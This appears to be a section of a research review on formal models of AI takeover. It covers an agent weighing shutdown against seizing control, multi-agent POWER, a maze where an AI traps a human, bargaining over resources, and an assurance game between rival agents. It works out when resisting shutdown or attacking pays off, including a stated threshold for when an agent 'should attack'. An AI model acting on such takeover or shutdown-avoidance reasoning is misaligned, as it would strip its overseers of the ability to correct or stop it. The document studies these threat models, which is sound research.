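An agent's best alternative also depends on how other people treat it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models one AI agent working under one human authority. The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step until the authority shuts it down, which happens with a fixed probability on each step. It can instead accept a one-time penalty to take control, after which nobody can shut it down.

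With a discount rate of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 minus the loss from fighting. The agent therefore fights if that loss is below about 49. With a discount rate of 0.5, it cooperates even if fighting causes no loss and the chance of shutdown is 50% per step.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and end in shutdown, the patient agent would need a success probability of about 0.51 to prefer takeover, even if the attempt carried no other penalty. If the chance of shutdown under cooperation were only 0.1% per step, cooperation would be worth about 91, and the agent would need a success probability of 0.92. An authority that rarely shuts agents down therefore gives them less reason to fight it, but it also has fewer chances to stop a bad agent.

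Saklakov then lets the authority choose whether to trust the agent or shut it down first. The authority knows what the agent stands to gain by fighting. If the agent would lose nothing by fighting, the authority can't safely trust it, and no peaceful outcome is stable. If the agent would lose by fighting, both sides can do best by cooperating. This is an advance on a world with fixed rules, but Saklakov overstates the 2021 theorems. He reports that optimal agents avoid shutdown under almost all reward functions, whereas the theorems prove this only for most.

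### POWER in games with several players

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended the definition of POWER to games. Each player receives a randomly chosen goal, then all players choose their actions at the same time. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if it chose the best action for each goal while the other players kept their current strategies. POWER therefore depends on the other players' strategies as well as on the state of the world.

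The main result covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Their POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each is already doing the best it can against the others. This is because each player's best available reward is at least as high as the reward it expects, and the expected rewards add up to c.

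For example, suppose an agent hides $1 in one of two accounts and a tax inspector audits one of them. The inspector gets the money if she picks the right account, and otherwise the agent keeps it. If the agent always uses the first account and the inspector always audits the second, the agent's POWER is 1. The inspector's POWER is also 1, because she could win every time by auditing the first account instead. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only $1 to win. If both choose between the accounts with equal probability, each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

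As players get better at the game, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, and the total falls towards c. At that point, one player can have more POWER only if the others have less. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity and suggests it supports the idea that agents would start fighting over resources once they became advanced enough.

The result is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the players' payoffs sum to a constant. Courts and markets are useful largely because they let people achieve more together than they could separately, which a constant-sum game rules out. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards don't compete for POWER. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a measure of how well players' goals agree that would cover the cases between constant-sum games and identical rewards, but leaves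 open how that measure relates to POWER. The result also assumes that players act only once, so nobody can gain control now and use it later.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo put two agents in the same grid world, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human learns first, finding the best policy for each reward function while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze each policy, and the AI learns its best response to it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed.

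They measured each agent's POWER for every pair of positions and calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A correlation of 1 means that positions good for one agent are also good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other.

On a three-by-three grid, the two agents had identical POWER everywhere when their goals were always identical. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. It rose to about zero when the agents had the same goal roughly one time in five and unrelated goals otherwise.

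In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) repeated the experiment with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. In one version the agents could pass through each other, and in another they could not share a cell, so each could block the other.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can pass through each other | Correlation when they can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
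| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the opposition between short-sighted agents, because standing next to each other limited them both, so both did better apart. It increased the opposition between patient agents. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human had very little POWER. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

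Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for the general pattern that agents with unrelated goals tend to want opposing positions unless someone works to align their goals. Harris adds that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

Another reason for caution about the results without blocking is that each agent's reward depended on where both agents were, so the human faced a new set of rewards whenever the AI moved. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would have been exactly zero. The AI also gained little from the human's bad positions in these runs. Its POWER depended mostly on its own position, and the positions that were good for it happened to be bad for the human. Only the corridor results clearly show an AI gaining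 from a person's confinement.

The frozen human is also a poor model of an institution. A legislature that saw an agent blocking people's way could change the law, but the human in the maze keeps following a policy learned before the AI could act deliberately. The two agents can't pay each other to move, promise to take turns or divide up work, and the human can't call on a second AI for help. The experiments therefore leave out most of the ways people might give an agent options.

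### Bargaining without a seizure

Some recent formal work includes exchange and the division of labour. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI systems as two parties that bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Without them, it produces a fraction of its full output, and this fraction measures the AI's independence from people.

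Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will give up that quarter only if it would otherwise lose more than a quarter of its output. So trade can leave both sides better off only if the AI would produce less than 75% of its full output without people, assuming that a quarter of resources is also enough to maintain human labour and institutions. If the AI needs nothing from people, it will give up those resources only if people could destroy more than a quarter of its output in a conflict.

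The AI's capability doesn't appear in the first condition, because doubling what it can produce both with and without people leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that more capable AI will depend less on people and lose a smaller share of its output in a conflict. New kinds of human work could keep it dependent on people.

In the model, people can also end up worse off without any seizure of control. Each side accepts any agreement that is better than what it would get if bargaining failed. If people had a payoff of 100 before AI and expected a conflict to leave them with 60, they might accept an agreement that gave them 70. They would have lost 30 even though the courts stayed open and nobody broke a contract.

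Mohseni reports a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that the systems could trade with people repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Barnett, whom Mohseni also cites, argues that such a system would also have less reason to harm people.

Trade can also fail when both sides would gain from it. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains, an agent that doesn't know what others will accept has to weigh the benefit of demanding better terms against the risk of refusal. Sometimes the agents' demands are incompatible, and uncertainty about each other's abilities and aims can lead to costly conflicts that both sides could have avoided.

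### Agreements and rival agents

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) are about binding agreements between agents. The ten-outcome example shows why it matters whether agreements are binding. Suppose people offer the agent lawful access to three of the six end states it could otherwise reach only by seizing control. If it can rely on the offer, keeping institutions gives it six end states and an average value of 6/7, the same as a successful seizure. Any risk of failure then makes seizing control worse on average. If the agent thinks people will honour the offer only with probability h, an attempt has the higher average value when

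p > 0.7 + 0.3h

An offer the agent trusts half the time raises the required success probability from 0.70 to 0.85, and an offer it doesn't trust at all has no effect. Courts that enforce agreements between people and AI systems could therefore protect themselves by making such offers believable.

Rival AI agents can make a seizure more or less likely. Suppose two agents each have a 60% chance of seizing control if the other holds back, and every loser is shut down. If both try, each wins half the time. If only one tries and fails, the other carries on under institutions. The average value to the first agent is then:

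| First agent | Second agent holds back | Second agent tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Tries to seize control | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Each agent does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or attacking. On these averages, an agent should attack if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that its rival will. If stronger institutions cut the success rate of a lone attack from 60% to 50%, the threshold rises to 57%.

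Game theorists call this an assurance game, because players do best by cooperating, but only if they trust each other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the same kind of game to people and AI, and argues that current AI development doesn't meet the conditions for cooperation. Even developers can't see AI systems' goals, the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare, and they have no way to deal with people who break an agreement. Institutions might help with the last two problems, for example by letting an AI system complain to a court, but a court couldn't uncover goals that the system hides.

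Several AI agents might also work together against people. Saklakov mentions this possibility but proves nothing about it. In a 2026 post on teams of AI agents, Anthropic warns that agents trained individually to behave well may still misbehave as a group. Most safety research has studied single agents, so we know little about whether agents stay safe when they work together as an organisation.
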